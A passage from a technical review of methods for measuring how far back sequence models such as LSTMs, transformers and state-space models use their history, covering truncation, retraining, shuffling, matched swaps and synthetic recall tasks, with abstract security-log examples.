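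The effective context length was more than twice the distance that errors travelled back during training, which was about 70 tokens. This is possible because the network carries its state from one stretch of training text to the next and applies the same weights at every step, so a network that learns to retain information for 70 steps may retain it for longer. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, found that passing errors back through 4 words instead of 35 raised an LSTM's perplexity only from 84 to 88. The limit of 20 events in Tiresias's training therefore does not show that it ignores older events.

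### Retraining the model for each window length

An experimenter can instead train a separate model for each window length, as Mäntylä and colleagues did with their Android and HDFS logs. This measures how well a model of that kind can predict when it never sees more than *k* events, whereas cutting the history at test time measures how much of the history one trained model uses. The results can differ because a model trained on full histories may rely on an old event even when recent events contain almost the same information.

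Chelba and colleagues retrained LSTMs on Wall Street Journal text, using windows of 4, 8 and 12 words that did not extend back past the start of the sentence.

| What the LSTM sees | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 4 words | 106 |
| Last 8 words | 93 |
| Last 12 words | 90 |
| The sentence so far | 95 |
| Everything so far | 84 |

The best counting model had a perplexity of 143 with the last 4 or 8 words. Most of the LSTM's lead over it therefore comes from better use of a few recent words.

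The LSTM limited to the previous 12 words did better than the one given the whole sentence so far, although it never saw more context. The difference must come from training. Chelba and colleagues point out that, for every prediction, the error signal in their windowed LSTMs passes back through the whole window. Ordinary training divides the text into segments and stops the signal at each boundary, so the first words of a segment contribute little to training.

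The perplexity of Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM rose by 25% when its context was cut to 13 tokens at test time. Chelba and colleagues' LSTM, retrained with a window of about that length, came within about 8% of the version with unlimited history. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the difference between these results to the different training, though the two LSTMs also differed in other ways. They treat the losses from cutting context at test time as upper limits, because a model trained on short histories would probably lose less. Measuring effective context length without retraining may therefore overestimate it.

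For music, the two methods gave similar results. Fathi (2026), in *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, represented folk tunes as a series of short steps, each with its highest note, and trained small transformers to predict the next step. The models' windows ranged from 6 steps (less than half a bar in 4/4 time) to 336 (21 bars), and Fathi scored all the models on the same targets. The loss was 71% (0.986 bits per step) lower with the longest window than with the shortest, and most of the improvement came beyond 48 steps. When Fathi shortened the history given to the trained 336-step model, it lost most of this gain. The gain came mainly from copying repeated passages, so it reflects how often the tunes repeat. In recorded piano performances, where exact repeats are much rarer, the loss fell by only 9%.

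Retraining can also give misleading results. An earlier draft of Fathi's study wrongly found no benefit beyond 16 steps, partly because pieces had leaked between the training and test data, and partly because the model averaged over all positions in its window and so could not pick out a distant one. Another version of the model had a window of 336 steps but could copy only from roughly the nearest half of it. Even with a suitable design, whether a model with a 96-step window learned to copy depended on the random starting values of its weights. A flat curve may therefore mean that the models failed to learn to use the longer windows. Training several models at each length would help to check this.

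Longer windows can also make training less effective. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), language models generally performed best when trained with windows of intermediate length. So older events may still be informative even if loss rises at the longest windows.

### App use with one to fifty preceding sessions

In *Social Media Use Is Predictable from App Sequences*, Peters, Chi and colleagues (2024) retrained models for different lengths of history to predict whether the next app a person used would be a social media app. The data came from 99 Android users, with two weeks of records each and 282,639 app sessions in total.

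They trained a separate model for each history length from 1 to 20 preceding sessions, and another for 50. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen social media session than to a randomly chosen session of another kind. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Preceding sessions | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Best length | 0.789 (17 sessions) | 0.775 (13 sessions) |
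| 50 | 0.787 | 0.775 |

Predicting from the last app alone achieves about 60% of the best LSTM's advantage over guessing. The gains from adding sessions levelled off after three to ten. Performance peaked at 17 sessions, but this is not a precise limit, because the LSTM did almost as well with 50 sessions and Peters and colleagues chose the best length by its test score.

The improvement with longer histories may also depend little on particular old sessions. In the main analysis, which used 20 preceding sessions, the LSTM's AUC was 0.782 across all users but averaged only 0.699 within individual users. The model was therefore partly distinguishing people who use social media often from people who use it less. Twenty sessions, in any order, give a better estimate of how often someone uses social media than one session does. Measuring AUC within each user at every history length would show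 how much of the improvement remains when differences between users are excluded.

### The shortest window that is enough for one prediction

The effective context length describes an average. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measure how much context each prediction needs. For a history s and the token t that came next, the minimal context length is

MCL(s | t) = min { l : the last l tokens make t the top prediction, with a lead of at least δ }

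The lead is the gap in probability between the top two predictions, and δ is set to 0.2. In the invented example at the start of this section, S becomes the top prediction at *k* = 3 with a lead of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, which is above δ, so the minimal context length is 3.

Three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters were tested on stories, news, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. In the long documents, with histories of up to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of the sampled predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. Further tests on other languages, mathematics, medicine and computer code gave a similar pattern.

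Vakilian and colleagues kept only predictions that the model got right with confidence, so the percentage does not apply to all text. This filter makes the model's results more reliable evidence of how much history the text requires, but it excludes predictions that were hard even with the full history, some of which may depend on distant text.

The windows started at 32 tokens, so the results cannot show whether three tokens would have been enough, and questions like this matter for security alerts. In long documents the windows grew in steps of 64, so the second length tried was 96 tokens. The search also stopped at the first window that met the condition. A longer window might have reversed the prediction, as happened with the PowerShell events.

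A window can make the right token the top prediction and still give quite different probabilities from the full history. Vakilian and colleagues therefore define a second version that compares the whole distribution and does not need to know the right answer:

DaMCL(s, ε) = min { l : JSD(p_l, p_full) ≤ ε }

Here p_l and p_full are the probabilities given the last l tokens and given the full history. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of probabilities with their average, m = (p + q)/2, using the KL error:

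JSD(p, q) = √( ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m) )

In the invented example, the distance from the full-history output, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.26 with two events, 0.12 with three and 0.02 with ten. Three events are therefore enough for a threshold of 0.2, while the shortest window in the table that meets a threshold of 0.1 has ten events.

On real text, the two versions give very different percentages. The table shows how many predictions by LLaMA-3, one of the models, count as needing only a short window under each version.

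| Text | Window | Right answer (MCL) | Similar probabilities (DaMCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens or fewer | 75% | 36% |
| News | 64 tokens or fewer | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens or fewer | 78% | 32% |

The results also depend on the threshold. At 0.2, short windows were still the most common result. At 0.1, the distribution was flatter and sometimes U-shaped, with many predictions needing either very little of the history or nearly all of it. The U shape came mainly from histories of up to 200 tokens, so even the predictions that needed nearly all of the history used no more than about 200 tokens. The claim that most text needs only a short context is therefore well supported for predicting an easy next token correctly, but much less so for closely reproducing the model's probabilities.

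### When distant events make predictions worse

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measure how far the output changes when they remove everything before a given position. For a sequence x_0, …, x_T, their Effective Remembrance at position t is

EffRem_T(t) = TV( q(· | x_0 … x_T), q(· | x_t … x_T) )

where q stands for the model's probabilities for the next token. A value of 0 means that removing the tokens before t changes nothing, and 1 is the largest possible change. If the full history gives S and W probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the last three events give 0.65 and 0.35, then

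EffRem = ½ (|0.80 − 0.65| + |0.20 − 0.35|) = 0.15

If the full history instead gave each a probability of 0.50, Effective Remembrance would again be 0.15. But if S occurred, the loss would be 0.69 with the full history and 0.43 with only the last three events, so the older events would have made the prediction worse.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found this kind of harmful dependence in Mamba-2, a state-space model. They took versions trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on sequences of 8,192. The output of the largest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, depended strongly on the very first tokens, although text that far back normally has little bearing on the next word. Its perplexity also got worse beyond the training length, even though Effective Remembrance alone would suggest an excellent long memory.

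Their explanation is that the network has learned to use only the kinds of state that occur in the first 2,048 tokens when it starts from an empty state. On longer sequences, the state moves outside this range. In a smaller Mamba-2, for example, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

State passing is a remedy that trains the network a little further, starting most sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence. One sequence in ten still starts from an empty state, so that the network can also handle sequences with nothing before them. After 100 steps of this training, about 0.02% of the original training, the Mamba-2 models no longer got worse on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens.

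Starting from random numbers did not work for the larger models, even though it also exposed the network to new states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the starting states need to resemble those the network reaches on real sequences.

After state passing, distant tokens had less effect on the models' predictions for ordinary text, but the models did better on tasks that require distant information. In one task, a small Mamba-2 had to copy sequences of 300 tokens after training on sequences of at most 100. It got 27% of the characters right without state passing and 47% with it. State passing also improved results on BABILong, a set of questions about facts hidden in long filler text.

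### Restarting from an empty state

A recurrent network given a shortened history starts from an empty state, usually all zeros, and processes the remaining events as though they were the start of a sequence. If the network has learned that machines tend to log certain alerts when monitoring begins, the empty state itself raises the predicted probability of those alerts. The output then changes both because the older events are missing and because the network wrongly treats the remaining events as the first ones.

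An ideal prediction from the window alone would average over all the histories that could have come before it:

P(next | window) = Σ_past P(past | window) × P(next | past, window)

The memory measure that Braverman and colleagues proposed uses this average. Suppose the probe was equally likely to be A or B, and the network gives S a probability of 0.90 after A, L, T and 0.10 after B, L, T. The average over the two probes is 0.50, but the network might give S a probability of 0.20 if it reads only L, T from an empty state. If the actual probe was A, the full-history output differs from the average by 0.40 and from the empty-start output by 0.70, so the restart adds 0.30 to the measured difference.

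For short windows, an experimenter can estimate the average without restarting the network by finding every place in the data where the same *k* events occur, running the network on the full history each time, and averaging its outputs. Long windows recur too rarely for this method to work.

A practical alternative is a warm start, in which the experimenter runs the network on other sequences, saves the states it reaches, and uses each as the starting point for the last *k* events. Averaging the outputs over many starts gives an estimate of what the network predicts from the window. If the outputs hardly vary across starts, the window almost determines the prediction. Wide variation means that what the network carries from before the window still matters.

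Warm starts apply the idea behind state passing at test time only, so the network being measured stays the same. They are an imperfect substitute for the missing histories because the borrowed state may come from a sequence that would never lead into the window, or from one that contains its own probe and pushes the prediction towards the wrong exploit. Borrowing states from similar machines, at points where the next few events are similar, reduces both problems.

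Even without warm starts, if the distance between the outputs from an empty start and from the real history is small, the older events probably had little effect on that prediction. A large distance is ambiguous until a warm start rules out the restart as the cause. In the stable networks that Miller and Hardt studied, the effect of the starting state shrinks with every event. This ambiguity is therefore worst for windows of a few events, which are the ones needed to detect reliance on short patterns.

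Transformers have no recurrent state to restart, but cutting their input changes both its length and its content. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) separates the two effects on the BABILong benchmark. On one task with about 32,000 tokens of filler, the language model Opus answered at least 95% of the questions correctly when given the full text. Accuracy fell to 30% when a simple cut kept a quarter of the text and removed the fact needed for the answer. It stayed at 95% when the text was just as short but still contained that fact, so the drop came from losing the fact rather than from shortening the input.

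## Shuffling, replacing and deleting distant events

A truncation test removes all the older events at once, so it can show that a network uses them but not what information it uses. Its predictions might depend on the exact order of those events, or only on whether certain events occurred. A perturbation test distinguishes these possibilities by changing part of the history and measuring how the prediction changes.

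### What each change removes

Suppose a web server has logged the events A N B N L T, where N is an unrelated alert, and the most recent probe determines which exploit comes next. That probe is B, so the next event is exploit W. The experimenter keeps the last two events, L and T, and changes the older ones.

| Change | New history | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the four older events | B N N A L T | which events occurred, length | order |
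| Replace them with random events | N L N T L T | length | identity and order |
| Delete B | A N N L T | order of the other events | B, length, distance to A |

After the shuffle, a network that has learned the rule predicts S, because A is now the latest probe. A network that only tracks which probes have occurred makes the same prediction as before, but so does one that ignores the older events. Replacing the older events distinguishes these two. If replacement changes the prediction and shuffling does not, the network uses the identity of the older events but not their order.

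Deleting an event also moves earlier events closer to the target. In the example, A moves from six events before the target to five, so a recurrent network has one fewer step in which to lose information about it. Replacing B with N removes the probe without changing the distances.

Shuffling is a weak test on repetitive logs. If 45 of the 50 older events are the same alert, most positions hold that alert before and after the shuffle.

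### Word order and word identity in an LSTM

The best-known perturbation tests are in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, the 2018 study that also measured effective context length. Khandelwal and colleagues gave trained LSTMs 300 tokens of context and altered that context only at test time.

They first shuffled or reversed spans of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, at various distances from the target word. This raised the loss considerably within the most recent 20 tokens and very little further back. They then shuffled or reversed everything beyond a given point, which had no effect on the loss when that point was more than 50 tokens back. Replacing the same words with a random passage from the training data did raise the loss, so the network was using the distant words but not their order.

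As before, the average loss could hide a few predictions that do depend on distant order.

In another test, they deleted words by type, starting five tokens before the target. On news articles, deleting all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) raised perplexity by about 65%. Deleting the same share of words at random raised it by only 17%, so the number of missing words alone does not explain the increase. Deleting all the other words, such as "the" and "of", raised it by about 15%, about the same as random deletion.

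They also removed earlier occurrences of the word the network had to predict, to test whether it was copying that word from earlier in the sequence. The table shows how much perplexity increased on news articles.

| Change to the history | Target word also occurs in the last 50 tokens | Target word occurs only further back |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything beyond 50 tokens | 3.5% | 12% |
| Remove only the earlier occurrences | 9% | 2% |
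| Replace those occurrences with other words | up to 14% | almost no further change |

When a word had occurred recently, the network's prediction of it depended more on that earlier occurrence than on all the distant text, which suggests that the network was copying. The grammatical damage from removing a word probably doesn't explain this result, because replacing the word with another of the same part of speech hurt predictions more than removing it. The substitute may have given the network a wrong word to copy.

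When a word had occurred earlier only in distant text, that specific occurrence hardly affected the LSTM's prediction of it. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the LSTM keeps a rough impression of the topic from that far back. The distant text contained more useful information than the LSTM used, since adding a cache, which stores earlier states and lets the model copy from them, helped most with these words. Without the cache, perplexity on these words was 28% higher for news and 53% higher for Wikipedia.

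### Order at longer distances

A newer result seems to contradict the 50-token limit. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used the transformer Llama-3.1-8B to predict 30-token passages from up to 1,024 tokens of context, both intact and scrambled. The measure is the difference between two gains:

P(d) = perplexity reduction per token from extending the intact context past distance d − the same reduction with the whole context scrambled

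In all ten collections of text and speech, P(d) was still positive at close to 1,000 tokens and fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. The scrambled baseline is needed because perplexity also fell with longer context on sequences of random tokens, which have no order to exploit.

But scrambling the whole context also breaks up the words just before the target, so a positive P(d) at any length does not show that the order of the distant words matters. When Barenholtz scrambled one band of distances at a time and left all the nearer text intact, the effect stayed positive but faded faster with distance. Shuffling whole sentences made almost no difference beyond about 100 tokens. Distant order seems to matter little to this transformer too when the nearer text is intact.

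Deleting one earlier sentence at a time gave similar results. Deleting one of the nearest sentences made the prediction worse about 90% of the time, but deleting one more than 500 tokens back did so only 55–60% of the time. If distant sentences had no effect, noise alone would make the prediction worse about 50% of the time.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of noise at the start and at the end of a sequence. The models classified small images, which they read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. The table shows their accuracy.

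| Model | Intact image | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3, an earlier state-space model | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

The three recurrent models depended far more on the end of the sequence than on the start, and the transformer showed the reverse. With 97% of the image intact, Mamba did barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. But the last 32 pixels cannot contain nearly all the useful information, so most of Mamba's drop in accuracy must come from its reaction to the noise.

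The same objection applies to any perturbation test. An altered history may be unlike anything in the training data, so the loss may rise because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain that shuffling one input independently of the others creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to them. In their simulation, five inputs had equal influence on the outcome, but two were strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks made the correlated pair look more important than the other three, while a linear model ranked all five correctly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also warns about "impossible data", such as retired children.

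Events in a sequence usually depend strongly on one another, so shuffling them easily creates impossible histories, such as one with an exploit before the probe that prompted it.

Khandelwal and colleagues accept that their altered texts differ from the training data, so they treat the measured losses as upper bounds, as in their truncation test. Shuffling beyond 50 tokens did not raise the loss even though the text was strange. This result is firmer than the 65% increase from deleting content words. The random deletions control for the number of missing words, but text without nouns or verbs is much stranger than text with random gaps.

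Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model without the input being tested or shuffling its values only among similar cases. Both remedies can be adapted to sequences.

### Retraining on altered histories

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a separate transformer for each kind of alteration, so that no model met it for the first time in the test. They measured usable information, which is how much a context lowers the loss of a given type of model once that model has trained with it. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

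share lost = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where L_none is the loss without the older text, L_full the loss with it intact and L_altered the loss with it altered. If these losses were 3.00, 2.90 and 2.94, the alteration would remove 0.04/0.10, or 40%, of the usable information.

O'Connor and Andreas used models trained on Wikipedia articles. They altered a block of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact, and measured the models' loss on words at two distances from the block.

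| Change to the older 512 tokens | Share lost, targets up to 256 tokens after the block | Share lost, targets 256–512 tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the preceding 512 tokens of the article | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

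The order of distant words matters here, unlike in the LSTM study, but mostly because it determines which words are near each other. Moving whole sentences did little harm. Topic alone does not explain the benefit of the older text, because other text from the same article was a poor substitute. The percentages are shares of a small improvement, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

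O'Connor and Andreas also ran a test in which they altered the text only at test time, as in the LSTM study. Deleting particular types of word hurt predictions much more in this test than it did with retraining. In the retrained models, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the usable information at the nearer distance, and keeping only the content words slightly improved predictions at the longer distance. For transformers at least, deleting words only at test time exaggerates how much information they carried.

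Retraining on altered histories makes them no longer unusual inputs but, as with truncation, it shows what a type of model can learn to use, not what one trained network does use. The findings that an LSTM ignores the order of distant events and that a transformer benefits from it are therefore compatible.

### Swapping in a real history

A matched swap tests the trained network itself without showing it an artificial history. The experimenter keeps the last *k* events and replaces everything older with the older part of another real sequence that ends in the same *k* events. Take *k* = 2 and two machines:

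| Machine | Older events | Last two events | Next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A N N | L T | S |
| 2 | N B N | L T | W |

Swapping the older events turns machine 1's history into N B N L T, which is machine 2's real history. The experimenter can therefore run the network on both machines' histories and compare its outputs without editing anything. The network also never has to restart from an empty state in the middle of a sequence.

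Suppose the network gives S a probability of 0.80 after machine 1's own history and 0.20 after the swap. S is what happened on machine 1, so the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.61. Over many swaps, the results can fall into four patterns:

| Output | Average loss on the original next event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign that the network uses anything before the last *k* events |
| Changes | Rises | Older events affect the prediction and improve it |
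| Changes | Same | Older events affect the prediction without improving it |
| Changes | Falls | Older events make the prediction worse |

If a single swap changes nothing, the network may still use the older events, because both histories may contain the same probe. The experimenter should therefore use many donor histories, including some with the other probe. A rise in loss does not identify the event responsible. The older events may only reveal what kind of machine it is, or they may contain an earlier T followed by S that the network copies. Donors from similar machines, with and without such a repeat, would help distinguish these cases.

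The statistical basis is the local permutation test, which here checks whether the older part of the history carries any information about the next event once the last *k* events are known. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) describes the general procedure, which here means swapping older histories only within groups of cases whose last *k* events are the same or similar. If the older events add no information, the real histories should predict the next event no better than the swapped ones. If a network's average loss is lower with the real histories than in each of 99 random rounds of swapping, the p-value is 1/100. The calculation assumes independent cases, so the targets should come from different machines.

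A history whose last *k* events occur nowhere else has no partner to swap with, so the test cannot cover it. In the earlier example with ten kinds of event, a swap with *k* = 9 could test only about 9% of positions. These positions have the most common windows, where short patterns are easiest to learn, so the result may not apply to rare attacks. Highly repetitive logs such as HDFS offer far more matches.

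Matching recent windows less strictly gives each sequence more possible partners. A later paper with the same main title, *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), lets the analyst form the groups after looking at Z, but not at X or Y. For sequences, this could mean treating similar alerts as equal. But joining one machine's older events to a slightly different recent window again creates an artificial history, which may look unlike any real one.

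### Shuffled histories in recommender systems

Recommender systems predict which item a user will choose next, and researchers have used shuffling to check whether the order of past choices matters. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) trained the recurrent network GRU4Rec and the transformer SASRec on 15 datasets in their original order, then shuffled the test histories. For five of the datasets, the table shows how often the top ten recommendations included the right item.

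| Dataset | GRU4Rec, original | GRU4Rec, shuffled | SASRec, original | SASRec, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30Music (songs) | 20.4% | 1.1% | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| MovieLens-20M (films) | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Beauty (Amazon products) | 2.6% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| RetailRocket (online shop) | 25.0% | 23.2% | 32.6% | 31.5% |
| Foursquare (places) | 10.8% | 10.8% | 35.3% | 32.8% |

Klenitskiy and colleagues take a small drop as a sign that the dataset has little sequential structure. But on Foursquare, GRU4Rec recommended the same ten items before and after the shuffle, and it was far less accurate than SASRec. It may have been ignoring the histories altogether, in which case the unchanged recommendations would reflect the network more than the data.

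A full shuffle also moves the most recent item, so even a network that uses only that item would get worse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Pre-Trained Transformer for Next-Item Recommendation*, therefore kept the latest item in place and shuffled only the older ones. They tested GRU4Rec, SASRec and a newer model, HSTU, on seven datasets and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, whereas shuffling everything generally reduced it. The older items may still matter as a record of the user's tastes, since shuffling changes only their order.

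Even when order does matter, the network need not have learned a long pattern. Petrov, Chandar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?*, built a counting model in which each past item adds its own evidence, and recent items usually count for more:

score(a) = Σ_j w_j log P(a | item j) + popularity term

This model doesn't use combinations of past items, but shuffling would still change its output because the weights w_j depend on position. On three Amazon datasets, the better of this model and a similar one beat eSASRec, an improved version of SASRec, by 15–38%. One of the three was Beauty, where shuffling had reduced SASRec's correct recommendations by more than a third. Sensitivity to order is therefore weak evidence that a network combines events into longer patterns.

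Of the five datasets that Petrov and colleagues tested, only MovieLens-20M gave the transformer a clear advantage over these simple models, which scored 27% lower. But the order of events in MovieLens is partly artificial. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) finds that shuffling the training histories sharply reduces accuracy, and attributes much of the original order to the site's recommendation engine, which decides which films users see next. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) traces other patterns in an older MovieLens dataset to events with the same timestamp and to the way the data were sorted. Shuffling a security log could give a similarly misleading result if the software lists simultaneous alerts in a fixed order. A network that learned this order would do worse after a shuffle, even though the order carries no information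 about the attacker.

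## Artificial sequences in which only a distant event helps

In real sequences, recent events often carry some of the same information as distant ones, and nobody knows for certain which event determined the next. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) adds that real sequences mix several demands on memory, which makes it hard to tell why a model fails. Artificial data avoid these problems because the experimenter creates a planted dependency, a rule by which a known earlier event determines a later one, and fills the gap between them with events unrelated to the later one.

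In an earlier example, fifty routine alerts separated the probe (A or B) from the matching exploit (S or W), so a model that saw only the last fifty events could predict only half the exploits. Suppose we replace those alerts with fifty random events, each drawn from a set of three. A network that still predicts 95% of the exploits correctly must be carrying information about the probe across all fifty events. It can't be doing this by memorising whole histories, because there are about 7 × 10^23 ways to fill the gap and a new sequence will almost never repeat one seen in training.

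Data are not suitable just because they are artificial. In the repeating cycle described earlier, ten recent bits were enough to predict everything.

### Recall, copying and retrieval

In a delayed recall task, the network reads a series of random values and then outputs the one that came a set number of steps before the end. The values are independent, so the network can't infer that value from the others.

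In a copying task, the network has to reproduce a whole string after a delay. In Ziv's version, a three-letter string and a delay of five steps give this input and correct output:

A B A _ _ _ _ _ : _ _

_ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ A B A

The colon is the signal to start copying. The network must remember the string throughout the delay, and the string's length and alphabet determine how much information that involves. Ten characters from an alphabet of eight contain 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits. With a delay of 1,000 steps, a network that outputs only blanks is right at 99% of steps, so Ziv scored only the copied characters. Selective copying, a task in the benchmark *CogScale* (2026), adds distractions, and the network must output only the marked items.

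Key-value retrieval, also called associative recall, tests whether a network can find one item among many. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, give this example:

A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2

If a sequence pairs C with 7 and C appears again later, the correct prediction is 7. Each sequence has new random pairs, so a model can't learn in training which value belongs to C. The task therefore tests whether the model can copy a value from a distant point earlier in the same sequence.

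A model can beat a blind guess without knowing which value belongs to which key. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, drew values from a set of 26, so a blind guess is right 3.8% of the time. With 32 key-value pairs, a model that outputs any value from the sequence is right 6.8% of the time. Boesch and Wee also reassigned the values to different keys in the test sequences and scored the models against the old answers. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 4%, as it should if the model retrieves the value now paired with the key.

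### How far back small networks can recall

In *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022) trained each network to read a sequence of 10 to 15 random numbers between 0 and 1 and output the number at one position, counted from the end. Because the length varied, the input did not show which number was the target until the sequence stopped. A network trained to output the fifth number from the end therefore had to keep the latest five at every step.

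Always answering 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25. The table shows the results for a simple recurrent network with one layer of five cells.

| Position from the end | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | close to 0, learned quickly |
| 5 | close to 0, learned more slowly |
| 6 to 8 | about 0.15 |
| 9 and 10 | about 0.25 in most runs |

Illium and colleagues then tested simple networks with up to five layers of 20 cells, and LSTMs and GRUs with up to three layers of 10. A simple network with one layer of *n* cells could reliably recall the *n*th number from the end. LSTMs did worse, and none recalled the tenth number well. GRUs behaved similarly. The researchers suspect that LSTMs needed more training, since they have four times as many weights for the same number of cells.

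When every sequence had ten numbers, a single layer of two cells could recall the tenth number from the end. That number was always the first, so the network could store it and ignore the rest. Varying the length of the sequences would rule out this shortcut.

These distances are short partly because the network has to remember so much. To recall the tenth number from the end of a sequence of unknown length, it must hold ten numbers at once, whereas remembering whether a sequence began with A or B takes one bit. The tasks that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used to introduce the LSTM in 1997 were closer to the one-bit case, and some had delays of more than 1,000 steps. In one task, the network had to report the order in which two special symbols had appeared among irrelevant ones. Ziv notes that even one-layer networks had copied 30 bits after delays of 1,000 steps or more. With 150 bits, some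 of the smaller one-layer networks failed after any delay, while deeper networks of the same size succeeded. A maximum memory distance therefore means little unless the experimenter also states how much the network had to remember.

*A Technical Note on the Architectural Effects on Maximum Dependency Lengths* (2024) gives a procedure for finding the maximum delay. It trains five new networks at each delay, starting at one step, and doubles the delay as long as at least four of the five succeed. After the first failure, a binary search between the last two delays finds the limit. For example, if the networks succeed at 32 steps and fail at 64, the next delay is 48.

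### Recall and copying in newer recurrent models

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that modern recurrent models can recall a great deal, but their success depends heavily on training. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba solved retrieval and copying only within a narrow range of learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Earlier studies could easily have missed this range.

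The network's shape also mattered. A 12-layer Mamba copied with 0% accuracy, and doubling the number of layers raised this only to 16%. Widening the 12 layers instead, to the same total number of weights as the 24-layer network, raised it to 100%. Failure on an artificial task is therefore weak evidence that an architecture cannot do the task. In *HiPPO Zoo* (2026), LSTMs reached only about 60% on key-value retrieval even with ten times the capacity and data, but that may also be a failure of training.

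How much a model can retrieve depends mainly on the size of its recurrent state. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested recurrent models that store associations in a matrix. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. A single layer of DeltaNet, one of these models, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a sequence of about 16,000 tokens. Another single layer copied 4,096 random tokens with 90% accuracy.

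Models may fail on sequences longer than those in training. Cao (2026), in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, trained models on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on sequences up to eight times as long. These are the results for the largest state Cao tested.

| Model | 512 tokens, 128 pairs | 1,024 tokens, 256 pairs | 2,048 tokens, 512 pairs | 4,096 tokens, 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
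| Mamba-2 | 100% | 96.8% | 62.2% | 18.9% |
| RWKV-7 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 39.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 42.4% |
| RetNet | 99.9% | 47.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The number of pairs grew with the length, so the fall could come from having more to remember or from having to remember it for longer.

Boesch and Wee separated these two factors. Their best small model, a version of Gated DeltaNet, retrieved values from 32 pairs with 98% accuracy. They then gave a two-layer version only four pairs, followed by distracting tokens and the query. Its accuracy was about 2%, no better than guessing, both in sequences of 64 tokens and in longer ones, so gradual forgetting doesn't explain the failure. Boesch and Wee conclude that the model had never learned to store the pairs and ignore the distractors.

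When the gap between the pairs and the query varied during training, so that the model also saw easy cases, the same architecture's accuracy rose to 100% in the best runs. Seven of ten runs scored above 80%, compared with one of ten when the gap was always at its maximum. These models read the sequence in both directions, which a next-event predictor can't do. However, a version that only read forwards also succeeded in five of ten runs.

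### Conflict cases

Recall tasks have no useful short patterns. Because real data have many, a more realistic test includes both a useful short pattern and the distant event, then checks which one the network uses for its predictions.

Suppose again that each sequence is equally likely to begin with A or B, and that it ends in S if it begins with A and in W if it begins with B. Random filler of varying length follows the first event, and then one of two three-event patterns comes just before the last. The pattern is L L T in 90% of the sequences that end in S, and T L L in 90% of those that end in W.

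| First event | Last three events before the answer | Answer | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L L T | S | 45% |
| B | T L L | W | 45% |
| A | T L L | S | 5% |
| B | L L T | W | 5% |

The bottom two rows are conflict cases, in which the short pattern predicts the wrong answer. The next table compares three predictors. One uses only the last three events, one always uses the first event correctly, and one uses the first event but gets it wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the pattern.

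| Predictor | All sequences | Pattern agrees with first event | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pattern | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Full history | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full history, imperfect memory | 90% | 90% | 90% |

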